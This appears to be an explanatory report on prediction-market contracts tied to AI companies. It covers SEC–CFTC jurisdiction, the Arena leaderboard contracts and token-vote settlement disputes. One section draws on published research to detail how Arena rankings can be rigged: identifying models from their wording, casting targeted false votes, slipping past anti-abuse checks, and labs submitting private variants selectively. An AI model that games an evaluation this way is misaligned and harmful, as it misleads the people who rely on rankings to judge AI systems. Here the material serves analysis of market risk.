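| Will OpenAI's chief executive leave this year? | Probably not | Whether costs such as severance pay are enough |

An exchange could defend the revenue contract by saying that a quarterly report affects nothing because it only records sales already made, but this argument is weak. The contract depends on the amount of revenue, and a clause about financial statements would mean very little if it excluded the figures in them. The same contract on OpenAI would be harder to settle, because a private company does not have to publish quarterly accounts, but the legal answer would be the same.

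The market-value contract is based on a single security, because market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so securities law can reach it without the clause on company events. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan and a former SEC chairman, has warned that a contract that pays if a share falls below a certain price could closely resemble a security-based swap, according to Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026). Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* reaches a similar conclusion about contracts that reference a security.

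Even if this contract were not a security-based swap, another exclusion would probably keep it outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. The options exchange operator Cboe has pointed to a provision that excludes options on securities, including options "based on the value thereof", from the CFTC's definition of a swap. OpenAI has no public share price, so a contract on its value would have to use a funding round or private share sales, but it would still depend on what investors pay for one company's shares.

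The listing contract's legal status is less certain because companies can list in different ways. In an ordinary public offering, the company sells new shares for cash, which immediately changes its balance sheet. In a direct listing, existing shareholders can sell their shares without the company raising anything. A contract on an announcement, such as Katten's example of when SpaceX would officially announce its offering, is less directly tied to the company's finances. An exchange could word its contract with these differences in mind, but OpenAI would probably want to raise money from a listing, so the SEC would have the better argument in most cases.

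The contract on the chief executive is the hardest for the SEC to claim. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave. Their departure could have damaged the company badly, but that damage would have come from the employees' decisions. A fall in the share price after a resignation costs shareholders money without changing the company's accounts. The company might owe severance pay, and if "directly" doesn't depend on the size of the effect, even a small payment could bring the contract under securities law. But almost everything a company does costs it money, so under that reading the clause would cover nearly all company events.

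### Does a model release directly affect a laboratory's finances?

Exchanges already treat contracts on product launches as ordinary swaps. CLS Blue Sky Blog cites one filing that certified a contract on whether Apple would release a new product. The best defense of this practice is that operational milestones are distinct from financial results. Seward & Kissel describe this distinction but consider its legal status unsettled.

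In the exchanges' favor, a release does not itself bring in revenue. Customers must first decide to pay for the model, which depends on its price and on what competitors offer, and the laboratory needs enough computing capacity to serve them. A launch can even reduce profits for a while, since the laboratory must pay to run the new model before many customers have switched to it. A free research preview may produce no sales at all.

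The opposing argument is strongest for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, because the models are its main product. Businesses can start paying for a flagship model the day it goes on sale, and each week of delay postpones those sales. The revenue depends on customers' decisions, but that is true of any product. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post says it is hard to see how a new iPhone would not directly affect Apple's finances, and Apple depends less on any one launch than an AI laboratory does.

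This reading would also have large consequences outside AI. A win by the New York Knicks tends to help Madison Square Garden Sports, which owns the team, so, according to the post, contracts on Knicks games may be security-based swaps too. The SEC and the courts may not want to move much of the sports market to a different regulator, which gives them a reason to read "directly" more narrowly. A narrower reading would also make contracts on model releases less likely to count as security-based swaps.

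The wording of the contract could decide a close case. A contract on whether OpenAI will start selling a model by March 31 is more exposed to securities law than one on whether it will publish a preview. SWANS, which commented on the definition, suggested that the agencies start with the fact that settles a contract and what that fact is about. This approach would probably favor the exchanges, because a release contract settles on whether people can use a product, not on anything in the company's accounts.

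### What the SEC and CFTC have said about the border

The SEC and CFTC wrote joint rules defining swaps and security-based swaps in 2012. They excluded certain transactions that consumers enter into mainly for personal, family or household purposes. According to a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, this exclusion covers most bets made for entertainment. If so, a casual bet on a model release would be neither a swap nor a security-based swap, and the exchange would lose its federal defense against state gambling law.

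In September 2025, the heads of the SEC and the CFTC said they would look for ways to clarify the rules for event contracts, including those based on securities. According to North and colleagues, CFTC chairman Selig committed his staff on January 29, 2026 to working with the SEC on joint interpretations that would distinguish between swaps, security-based swaps, commodity options and security options.

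Then, on June 18, the agencies asked for public comment, including on whether they should clarify when an event "directly affects" an issuer's finances. The release contract's classification depends on that question. The CFTC's October proposal to confirm that event contracts are swaps cannot settle it alone, because the statute excludes security-based swaps from the CFTC's definition of a swap.

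While the question was open, Cboe applied to the SEC to list contracts on company results as options. Each contract would pay $1 or nothing, depending on a figure such as quarterly revenue. According to Free Writings & Perspectives' *Event Contracts at the SEC-CFTC Crossroads* (2026), Cboe argued that investors use such figures to value a company's shares, so an option on one of them is "based on the value" of the shares. MEMX, another exchange operator, proposed similar contracts in August.

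On October 13, the SEC approved Cboe's binary options on the key performance indicators of 23 companies. Hunter (2026), in *Six Things to Know About Cboe’s Binary KPI Options*, reports that the SEC accepted that these were options on securities, since the indicators contribute to the value of the companies' shares. On October 22, the SEC registered Cboe's clearinghouse for 18 months (EconoTimes, *SEC Grants Cboe Clear U.S. 18-Month Registration for Binary Options*, 2026), and Cboe launched the options on November 24 (Cboe, 2026).

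Cboe's original application, which appears in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), covered companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and SpaceX. Traders could bet on demand for AI through Nvidia's data center revenue or Alphabet's cloud revenue. The application did not cover Anthropic or OpenAI. Because the proposed rule named each company, Cboe would probably need another filing to add Anthropic.

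The options settle on the figure in the company's SEC filing, and a later correction does not change the payout. If the company stops reporting the figure, holders receive the option's last closing price. For example, if Nvidia stopped reporting its data center revenue, someone who owned an option on it that last closed at 76 cents would get 76 cents.

This approval left the argument over Kalshi's contracts open. In *Statement on the Commission’s Approval of a Proposed Rule Change*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) wrote that the order applied only to these options and did not foreclose CFTC jurisdiction over differently structured contracts on the same figures. He did not explain which structure would qualify. The clause on company events applies according to a contract's subject, so moving the same $1 bet on Nvidia's revenue to a CFTC exchange would not obviously change its classification.

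### Company contracts already on sale

Katten counted the contracts that one leading platform listed between October 2020 and May 2026. About 2% of them, or 25,767, referred to companies in the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In the first quarter of 2026, the platform listed 6,509 such contracts on 163 companies, up from 149 on 36 companies in all of 2024. Prediction markets have offered contracts on Amazon's capital spending, for example, much of which now goes to AI. At least one platform has also opened markets on the valuations of private companies.

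Exchanges have also filed certifications with the CFTC for contracts on public offerings, takeovers and Tesla's vehicle production. Kalshi has let customers trade on whether Anthropic or OpenAI would go public first. Polymarket has offered contracts on OpenAI's market value at the end of its first day as a listed company. Those contracts would be hard to defend as ordinary swaps if Americans could trade them.

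Established financial firms have objected. The Block's *Citadel urges SEC to assert oversight of event contracts* (2026) quotes a letter from Citadel's head of regulatory policy, Stephen Berger, who argued that an exchange should not be able to choose its regulator by how it describes a product. He also warned that insiders may know whether and how a company will report a figure. Finance Magnates' *Citadel Securities Wants SEC Oversight of Company-Linked Prediction Bets* explains that an options exchange cannot self-certify a contract and must first persuade the SEC and normally face public comment.

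Nasdaq asked the SEC and CFTC to have contracts on company results delisted from CFTC exchanges if they do not meet parallel SEC requirements. Citadel Securities and Nasdaq earn money from securities trading, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Better Markets' *The SEC Must Regulate Event Contracts on Public Companies* makes a similar case on behalf of retail investors.

In a letter of August 5, Kalshi opposed immediate approval of Cboe's options, arguing that it would be premature to approve new products before regulators had decided whether such contracts were swaps, security-based swaps or securities options. But the same uncertainty applies to the company contracts Kalshi already sells. *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that the SEC has begun to monitor prediction markets for insider trading and fraud. A case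 about a trader who bet on company results could force a court to decide whether the contract was a security.

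## The "best AI model" contracts and how they can be manipulated

"Best AI model" contracts settle according to a public ranking instead of a company's accounts, so they avoid most of the questions about company finances. But anyone with a web browser can vote in that ranking, including people who have bet on it.

Polymarket opens a contract on the leading company almost every month, and Kalshi sells a similar one on named models. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), Anthropic won on Polymarket every month from February to September 2026, and Google won in October. Trading in Polymarket's monthly contract fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's October contract drew less than $97,000. Everyone who held "Yes" to the end lost, because the top model, from Google, was not among the three Kalshi had listed.

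### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals which model wrote each answer.

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives every model a score *R* and chooses the scores that best fit all the recorded votes. On the scale in Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, the chance that model A beats model B is:

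P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On November 24, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,539 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,528. With an 11-point lead, Carbon should win about 51.6% of its votes against Argon. Few users would notice that difference, but it is enough to decide a contract.

Voters also tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, and Arena's "style control" setting adjusts the scores for this. It adds the length of each answer, and formatting such as headings, lists and bold text, to the statistical model as separate influences on the vote. A model that wins mainly by writing more loses some of its score. Style control was the leaderboard's default by the end of 2025, according to the contract terms in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*.

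Polymarket has sold contracts on both versions of the ranking under nearly identical names. Its June 2026 contract on the "top" AI model used style control, while its year-end contract on the "best" AI model does not. On the same day, a company could rank first under one contract's rules but not under the other's.

### The settlement terms, clause by clause

The June 2026 contract is a good example of Polymarket's current terms. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* gives them in full.

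The first clause specifies the overall text leaderboard with style control on. Arena also ranks models on coding, images and other tasks, but those rankings don't count for this contract.

Polymarket checks the table once, at noon Eastern time on June 30. Kalshi checks at 10 a.m. on its own settlement dates, so if a new model takes the lead at 11 a.m., the two exchanges can pay out on different results.

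Polymarket then orders the models by rank. Arena has long published a "Rank (UB)" (upper bound), which accounts for the margin of error around each score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models statistically better than it. Model A counts as statistically better than model B only if the bottom of A's margin is above the top of B's. Several models can therefore share first place.

If models tie on rank, Polymarket compares their scores, including any unrounded values in the data behind the table. If they are still tied, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins. This favors Anthropic over Google, and Google over OpenAI and xAI.

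Under the last clause, if Arena is offline at noon, Polymarket waits and uses the first check after the site returns. If Arena has closed for good, Polymarket uses "another resolution source", which the terms do not name, so traders could easily end up in a dispute. DeFi Rate reports a clearer rule for December 2026, under which the contract would pay "Other". The December rules also exclude models that Arena marks "AutoEval", a label that suggests an automatic score.

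Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the rulebook for its named-model contract, has different tie-breaks. Kalshi starts with Rank (UB), then compares the Arena score, the number of votes and the release date, with the earlier release winning. It ignores corrections Arena makes after the contract expires.

### How a change in the terms can change the winner

Polymarket's terms were shorter in 2025. The contract in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* paid on the highest Arena score, settled ties by alphabetical order of company name, and did not mention rank or unrounded scores. Polymarket still used score first in its weekly contracts for April 17 and 24, 2026 (Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* and *Top AI model on April 24?*), but it had changed to rank first by the May 8 contract (Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?*).

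The old and new terms give different results only when the displayed scores are equal but the unrounded ones are not. The model with the highest score always has a Rank (UB) of 1, because no rival's margin can lie entirely above its own. Comparing the scores of all the models in first place therefore picks out that same model.

Suppose these invented figures appear at noon on settlement day:

| Company | Score on the page | Unrounded score | Margin of error | Rank (UB) | Votes |
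|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,502 | 1,501.6 | 1,496 to 1,507 | 1 | 12,000 |
| OpenAI | 1,502 | 1,502.3 | 1,495 to 1,510 | 1 | 7,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,498 | 1,498.1 | 1,493 to 1,503 | 1 | 15,000 |

Under the 2025 terms, Google and OpenAI tie at 1,502 and Google wins because its name comes first alphabetically. Under the mid-2026 terms, all three companies tie on rank and OpenAI wins on score by 0.7 points. Someone with 100 "Yes" contracts on OpenAI would receive nothing under the first version and $100 under the second. A lead of 0.7 points means OpenAI's model should win 50.1% of its votes against Google's.

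Other contract terms give different results. If Kalshi used the scores on the page, its contract would pay on Google's model, which has more votes than OpenAI's. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* describes a market in which any tie on Rank (UB) made every "Yes" contract lose. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a contract on whether a company will reach first place on any day before a deadline, also does not count a tie for first.

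Alphabetical tie-breaks can also make an unlikely bet pay off. Polymarket's April 17 contract listed two versions of one Anthropic model, claude-opus-4-6 and claude-opus-4-6-thinking. The "thinking" version traded at 95.4 cents and the plain version at 0.8 cents. If the two had tied for the highest score, the plain version would have won because its name comes first alphabetically.

### Near and distant deadlines

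On May 13, 2026, seven weeks before settlement, Polymarket's June contract had $1 million in volume and 1,747 traders. Contracts with later deadlines attract far less trading. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* shows $10,000 in volume and 89 traders as of June 13, and its *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows $89,000 and 378 traders as of May 14.

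What a manipulator would try to do depends on how many people trade the contract. Changing the ranking is more profitable when there are many traders to win money from, while changing the price is easier when there are few traders to push it back.

### Rigging the votes

The ranking is vulnerable because a few hundred false votes can close a small gap in scores. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. Adding 100 false votes in its favor would raise its ratio of wins to losses from 1 to 1.02 and its score by about 3.4 points. About 330 false votes would make up an 11-point deficit. A recently released model has fewer votes, so each false vote changes its score more.

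The attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. Asking "Who are you?" often works, but Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name. A team from Google and four universities tested another method in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models, then trained a simple program to recognize a model from the words it used. With well-chosen prompts, the program identified most of the models with more than 95% accuracy.

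The team then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes, without touching the live site. Moving the second-placed model into first took 696 false votes, and moving the fifth-placed model there took 3,127. Arena randomly picks which models answer each prompt, so casting those votes would take about 45,000 prompts in the first attack and about 206,000 in the second.

Min and colleagues reduced this wasted effort. Arena had more than 190 models at the time, so each appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. But Arena estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's position. For example, an attacker who wants to lift the second-placed model can vote against the leader whenever it appears. The researchers' program tried to identify both models in every comparison and cast whichever vote helped the target most.

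They also used about 1.7 million past votes, covering 129 models, and found that a few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation with about 27,000 new votes, Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, rose 15 places. Such large jumps are less likely at the top of the table, where models usually have more votes.

The cost of an attack depends on Arena's defenses. The Google and university team estimated that without any defenses, the main expense would be about $440 to train the program that recognizes the model. If Arena rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and a newly trained program each time, at about $2.20, or $99,000 for the 45,000 prompts in the first attack. An attacker who had bought "Yes" at 40 cents would gain 60 cents per contract and need 165,000 contracts to recover that amount. Polymarket's busier months might have room for a position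 that large, but Kalshi's October market did not.

Arena already had protection against bots, limits on how often people could vote and checks for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and further tests to tell people from machines. The researchers found that an attacker could get past checks on voting patterns by copying the public ranking when voting on other models. As of January 2025, Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to rig the leaderboard.

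### Choosing which model to submit

A laboratory can improve its position without false votes by privately testing several versions of a model on Arena and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

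Some of the benefit of submitting many versions comes from luck. With a margin of error of about 20 points either way, a score typically misses the model's true level by about 10 points. If a laboratory submitted 27 equally good versions, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The advantage would shrink as the published model collected more votes, but a contract that settled a few days after the release might leave little time for those votes to come in.

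Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, so a submitter who can choose the higher-scoring copy benefits from chance.

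The researchers also argued that large companies gain from seeing more of Arena's prompts. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. In an experiment, replacing 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with Arena data raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model that improves this way may get better at pleasing Arena's voters without improving much at other tasks.

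Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that the company had submitted models. Arena's operators disputed some of the claims but, in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, welcomed the feedback and said they planned improvements. They also said that Arena shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. They did not deny private testing and defended it by saying they had helped Meta "like we have helped many other model providers in the past", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

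In April 2025, Meta reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard with a version of Maverick that was tuned for conversation and was not the publicly available one. LMArena (2025) later published a policy of listing only generally available models and publicly logging changes to its methods. This policy makes a repeat less likely, but a laboratory can still choose which of its models to make available.

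Selective submission is harder for traders to deal with than vote rigging because it may be an ordinary business decision by a laboratory that is unaware of the market. Employees can also learn from private testing how a model is likely to rank before the public knows it exists, which makes insider trading a serious concern.

### Moving the price instead of the result

Someone can also push up the price of a contract without changing the leaderboard. A company might want customers or journalists to see it as the favorite, or a trader might hope to sell at a higher price to people who wrongly assume the rise reflects news. If nothing else changes, whoever still holds the contracts at settlement loses money.

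In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), the economists Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long such a push lasts. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, the play-money site, many of them about AI. For each market, they chose at random whether to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five or leave it alone. They then compared average prices in the first two groups, which had started 10 points apart.

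| Time after the bets | Gap between the two groups | Share of the push that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders corrected less than half of the distortion in two months, partly because people learn from prices. A trader who sees a market rise from 50% to 55% may assume that somebody knows something they don't. Markets with more traders recovered faster. Markets with a matching question on Metaculus, which gave traders another estimate to compare, also recovered faster, although the evidence for this was weaker.

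These pushes were very cheap. Manifold's automated market maker holds a stock of "Yes" and "No" shares and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If it starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. A trader who spends about 106 mana on "Yes" leaves the market maker with 1,106 "No" shares and 904 "Yes" shares, which raises the price to 1,106 / (1,106 + 904) = 55%. At the exchange rate during the experiment, 106 mana was worth just over a dollar.

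To address the objection that mana is worth little, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The effect was still visible six days later. It seemed to fade faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Earlier research was more reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi describe a 1998 study in which the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and canceled them shortly before the start. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 election and found shorter-lived effects than the Manifold study did. A 2004 review by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had little visible effect on prices beyond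 a short transition. Robin Hanson, who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make prices more accurate, because informed traders profit by correcting them.

Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on informed traders noticing the wrong price and having enough money to correct it. That is plausible for Polymarket's June contract, which had 1,747 traders and a leaderboard that anyone can check, but much less plausible for the year-end contract, which had 89 traders. In the quarter of Rasooly and Rozzi's markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average, only 37% of the experimental price change disappeared within a week. Nobody has run the same experiment on Polymarket's AI contracts, and Polymarket's traders buy from one another instead of from a market maker like Manifold's, so the figures may not apply exactly.

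### Wash trading

A trader can also make a market look busier than it is by wash trading, which means buying and selling the same contracts through accounts they control. This doesn't necessarily change the price, but it makes the volume figures unreliable. The analytics firm Chaos Labs estimated that about a third of the trading volume in Polymarket's presidential market was probably wash trading (Fortune, 2024). Some traders may have done it in the hope that Polymarket would issue its own cryptocurrency token and give it to active users.

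Researchers at Columbia University looked for coordinated transactions by identifying groups of accounts that traded mostly with one another (Columbia Business School, *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds*, 2025). They estimated that wash trading made up an average of 25% of Polymarket's volume over three years, according to Fortune (2025). The estimated share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024 and fell sharply after April 2025. The researchers did not accuse Polymarket itself of wash trading. No method can identify wash trading with certainty, because some honest trading by market makers looks similar.

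Neither estimate is specific to AI contracts, so nobody knows how much of the June contract's $1 million in trading was genuine. Low fees make it cheap for people to trade with themselves, and that contract had generated only $60 in fees by May 13. On Kalshi, someone doing this would pay up to about $2 for every 100 contracts.

### Does a leaderboard contract meet the federal test?

Kalshi may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but this rule does not apply to Polymarket's offshore exchange. The word "readily" means that an exchange has to show that manipulation would be difficult, not impossible, since people can manipulate almost any market if they spend enough.

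Outsiders cannot read how Kalshi makes that case. On November 1, 2024, Kalshi (2024) certified a contract on how many points would separate the best OpenAI model from the best Google model. It filed the contract's terms publicly but kept its analysis of the core principles confidential. That contract looks more vulnerable to manipulation than one on which model ranks first. Someone who bet that the gap would exceed 20 points could profit from moving it from 19 to 21, even if the models' ranking never changed.

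Kalshi has some protection against large bets. In late 2024, it replaced its fixed limits on many contracts with "accountability levels", which let an exchange question traders who exceed a set amount and order them to stop adding to their positions. For the top-model contract, the level is $25,000 per model. A trader who bought 25,000 contracts at 40 cents would gain at most $15,000, which would easily cover an attack costing $440 but not one costing $99,000. The attacker could also hold a larger position on Polymarket, where Kalshi would not see it.

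Robinhood's *Best AI this week* describes a similar contract that bars employees of the organization behind the ranking, and anyone with important private information, from trading. These bans don't cover the most obvious potential manipulator, an ordinary trader who votes on Arena. Rigging the votes to win a bet would probably still break the federal ban on manipulation, but to prove it, investigators would have to match an exchange account with votes on a separate website.

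A contract on first place probably meets the test when the leader is well ahead and Arena's defenses work. It may not when two companies are within a few points of each other, since a few hundred false votes could decide the result. But an exchange certifies the contract before anyone knows how close the race will be, and it relies on defenses it does not control.

Kalshi's terms make this worse by using the ranking at a single, published time. An attacker needs to hold first place only at that moment, and the payout stands even if Arena removes the false votes later that day. Kalshi could reduce the risk by averaging the scores over a week and delaying payment until Arena had checked for suspicious votes. An attacker would then have to keep up the deception for days, though traders would wait longer for their money.

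## Disputed outcomes: who decides whether an AI milestone has been reached

Leaderboard contracts settle on a published number, but no such number exists for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work, and someone has to decide whether a company has built one. On Polymarket's offshore exchange, holders of a particular cryptocurrency token make the final decision. On Kalshi, the exchange decides. On Manifold and Metaculus, the question's author or the site's staff usually decide.

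### How Polymarket settles a contract

Traders call the person or system that supplies the resolution an "oracle". Polymarket's main oracle is UMA, a blockchain system in which people put up money behind their answers. Suppose the laboratory in the 35-cent release contract gives a few customers a preview on March 28, three days before the deadline. Polymarket describes these steps in its documentation:

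1. Someone proposes "Yes" and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post an equal bond. If nobody does, the contract pays "Yes", and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. If someone does challenge the answer, a second round begins with a new proposal.
4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders. Traders have 24 to 48 hours to submit evidence on the chat service Discord, and the vote then takes about 48 hours.

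A disputed Polymarket contract takes four to six days to settle. Polymarket can publish "additional context" to clarify the rules after trading has begun, as long as this does not change the fundamental intent of the question.

The bond discourages careless proposals, but it also discourages small traders from correcting a mistake. Someone with 100 "Yes" contracts can receive at most $100 and would have to risk $750 to dispute a wrong outcome. Small traders therefore depend on a larger trader with the same interest, and the least popular AI contracts may not have one.

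Until 2025, anyone could propose an answer. UMA then let Polymarket choose markets where only people with a good record could propose answers. UMA currently requires at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) uses the contract on which company has the best AI model as an example of a more complex question. Disputes fell by 68% in the first month, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). Anyone can still challenge a proposed answer.

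### How the token vote works

UMA weights each vote by the number of tokens the voter has "staked", or locked up in the system. Voters have 24 hours to submit a sealed vote and another 24 hours to reveal it, which UMA says stops them from adjusting their votes to match other people's. *DVM 2.0*, UMA's technical description of the voting system, requires votes representing at least 5 million tokens and agreement from holders of 65% of all staked tokens. If a vote misses either threshold, it moves to the next round.

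A UMA voter who backs the losing answer, or does not vote, loses 0.1% of their stake to voters on the winning side. This rewards people for agreeing with the majority, and is meant to work because strangers should find the truth the easiest answer to agree on. That is a reasonable expectation when the question is who won an election, but when it is whether a system counts as AGI, voters may find it easier to guess what the largest token holders think.

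The penalty for dishonest voting is also small. A voter with $1 million staked risks losing $1,000, but gains $10,000 from a false "Yes" if they hold 10,000 contracts. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) explains that UMA relies partly on an indirect deterrent, which is that a corrupt result should reduce the value of the token. A 1% fall would cancel this voter's gain.

A Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts (reported in Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). In roughly a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. The Defiant also reports that in most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

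Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets with the value of the tokens that voters had staked at the time. In 24 of these markets, an attacker could have gained more than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. Most AI contracts are too small to justify buying control of UMA's vote. But someone who already holds enough tokens would not need to buy them, and UMA has no independent review that could overturn a corrupt vote.

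### How Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus settle questions

Kalshi decides the outcome by applying the contract's filed terms to information from the source named in those terms. This takes between one hour and more than twelve hours, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. If the outcome is unclear, the Outcome Review Committee, a committee of the exchange's board, can make a binding decision, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. Underdog's *Settlement Issues & Disputes* tells customers that an app offering Kalshi's contracts cannot change the result.

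Kalshi can also settle a contract at its last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to resolve. If the argument over the March preview ended this way and the last trade was at 80 cents, someone with 100 "Yes" contracts would receive $80. Kalshi would not have to define "release", but anyone who could push up the price during the argument would profit.

On Manifold, the person who wrote a question normally resolves it, although moderators can step in. One author asked whether an AI that was "publicly accessible" before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, would win gold there. Mantic's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) reproduces the question with a long explanation of what the author meant. The author also planned to follow the result of a similar Manifold market if possible. The question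 resolved "No" on July 29, 2025.

Letting a question's author decide the outcome helps when the wording is vague, because the author knows what they meant better than anonymous token holders do. But traders then depend on one person's judgment and honesty. Metaculus relies less on the author. Its staff and moderators apply written criteria, and they can annul a question that has no clear answer so that it does not affect anyone's score.

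### Disputes over war, clothing and bitcoin

The largest settlement disputes have not concerned AI, but AI contracts could fail in the same ways.

In March 2025, Polymarket ran a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, with about $7 million in trading volume. The two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Someone proposed resolving the contract as "Yes" anyway, other traders challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters approved it. Polymarket blamed a large token holder and called the episode an unprecedented attack. Liu and colleagues use the case to show that clear public evidence does not guarantee a correct payout.

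More often, traders disagree about what a word means. Another Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts that he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. The first proposed answer was "Yes". The final answer, on July 8, was "No", although many news outlets had described the outfit as a suit, according to Particle News. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put the market's volume at $242 million, when all of UMA's tokens were worth $95 million. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

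In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract was stuck in a dispute over the word "permanent". The contract required a permanent end to hostilities between the United States and Iran, and the two countries had announced an interim agreement. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. Under the 65% threshold, that would be enough to block any answer, though not to impose one.

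Timing caused a third kind of dispute. Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 but didn't disclose the sale until after May 31. Polymarket added a clarification, which the losing traders say required public confirmation by the deadline, and UMA's voters chose "No". The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that two "Yes" holders sued in New York on July 3, arguing that Polymarket changed the terms after the event.

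Kalshi's largest dispute was over an exclusion in its contracts on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by a certain date. US and Israeli air strikes killed him on February 28, 2026. *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that Kalshi settled the market under a "death carve-out", so "Yes" holders did not get the payout they expected. A proposed class action, *Risch v. KalshiEX*, claims $54 million. According to Yellow's *Kalshi Faces Class Action Over $54M Khamenei Market After Invoking 'Death Carveout'*, the clause existed before Khamenei's death, but the plaintiffs say Kalshi did not disclose it adequately.

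An exchange has a legal reason to include such a clause, as the CFTC's example of Maduro leaving office shows. A contract on AI accidents could exclude war and terrorism for the same reason. If investigators then blamed an attack for a thousand deaths, "Yes" holders who had read only the title would probably be just as angry.

### Contracts on artificial general intelligence

Contracts on AGI mostly avoid defining the term by depending on whether a company says it has built AGI. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare displays two such contracts, which probably come from Kalshi. The terms in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* require an official announcement to "explicitly state" that the company has achieved AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. "Yes" stood at 64% for an announcement before 2029 and 73% for one before 2031.

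A reader could easily mistake these figures for the chance of AGI itself. The contract covers any company, "public or private", so on those words alone, a two-person start-up could settle it with a press release. That would let a trader buy "Yes" and then start a company to issue the press release.

The contract in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* is harder to exploit because only OpenAI's announcement counts. "Yes" stood at 26% for an announcement before 2028 and 44% for one before 2030. Polymarket's similar contract on an announcement before 2027 stood at 12% in early June 2026, with $78,000 in volume. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that the Polymarket contract's terms rely on several sources without a rule for choosing between them. If OpenAI published a cautious statement and newspapers reported it as a claim to AGI, UMA's voters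 would have to decide which source to follow.

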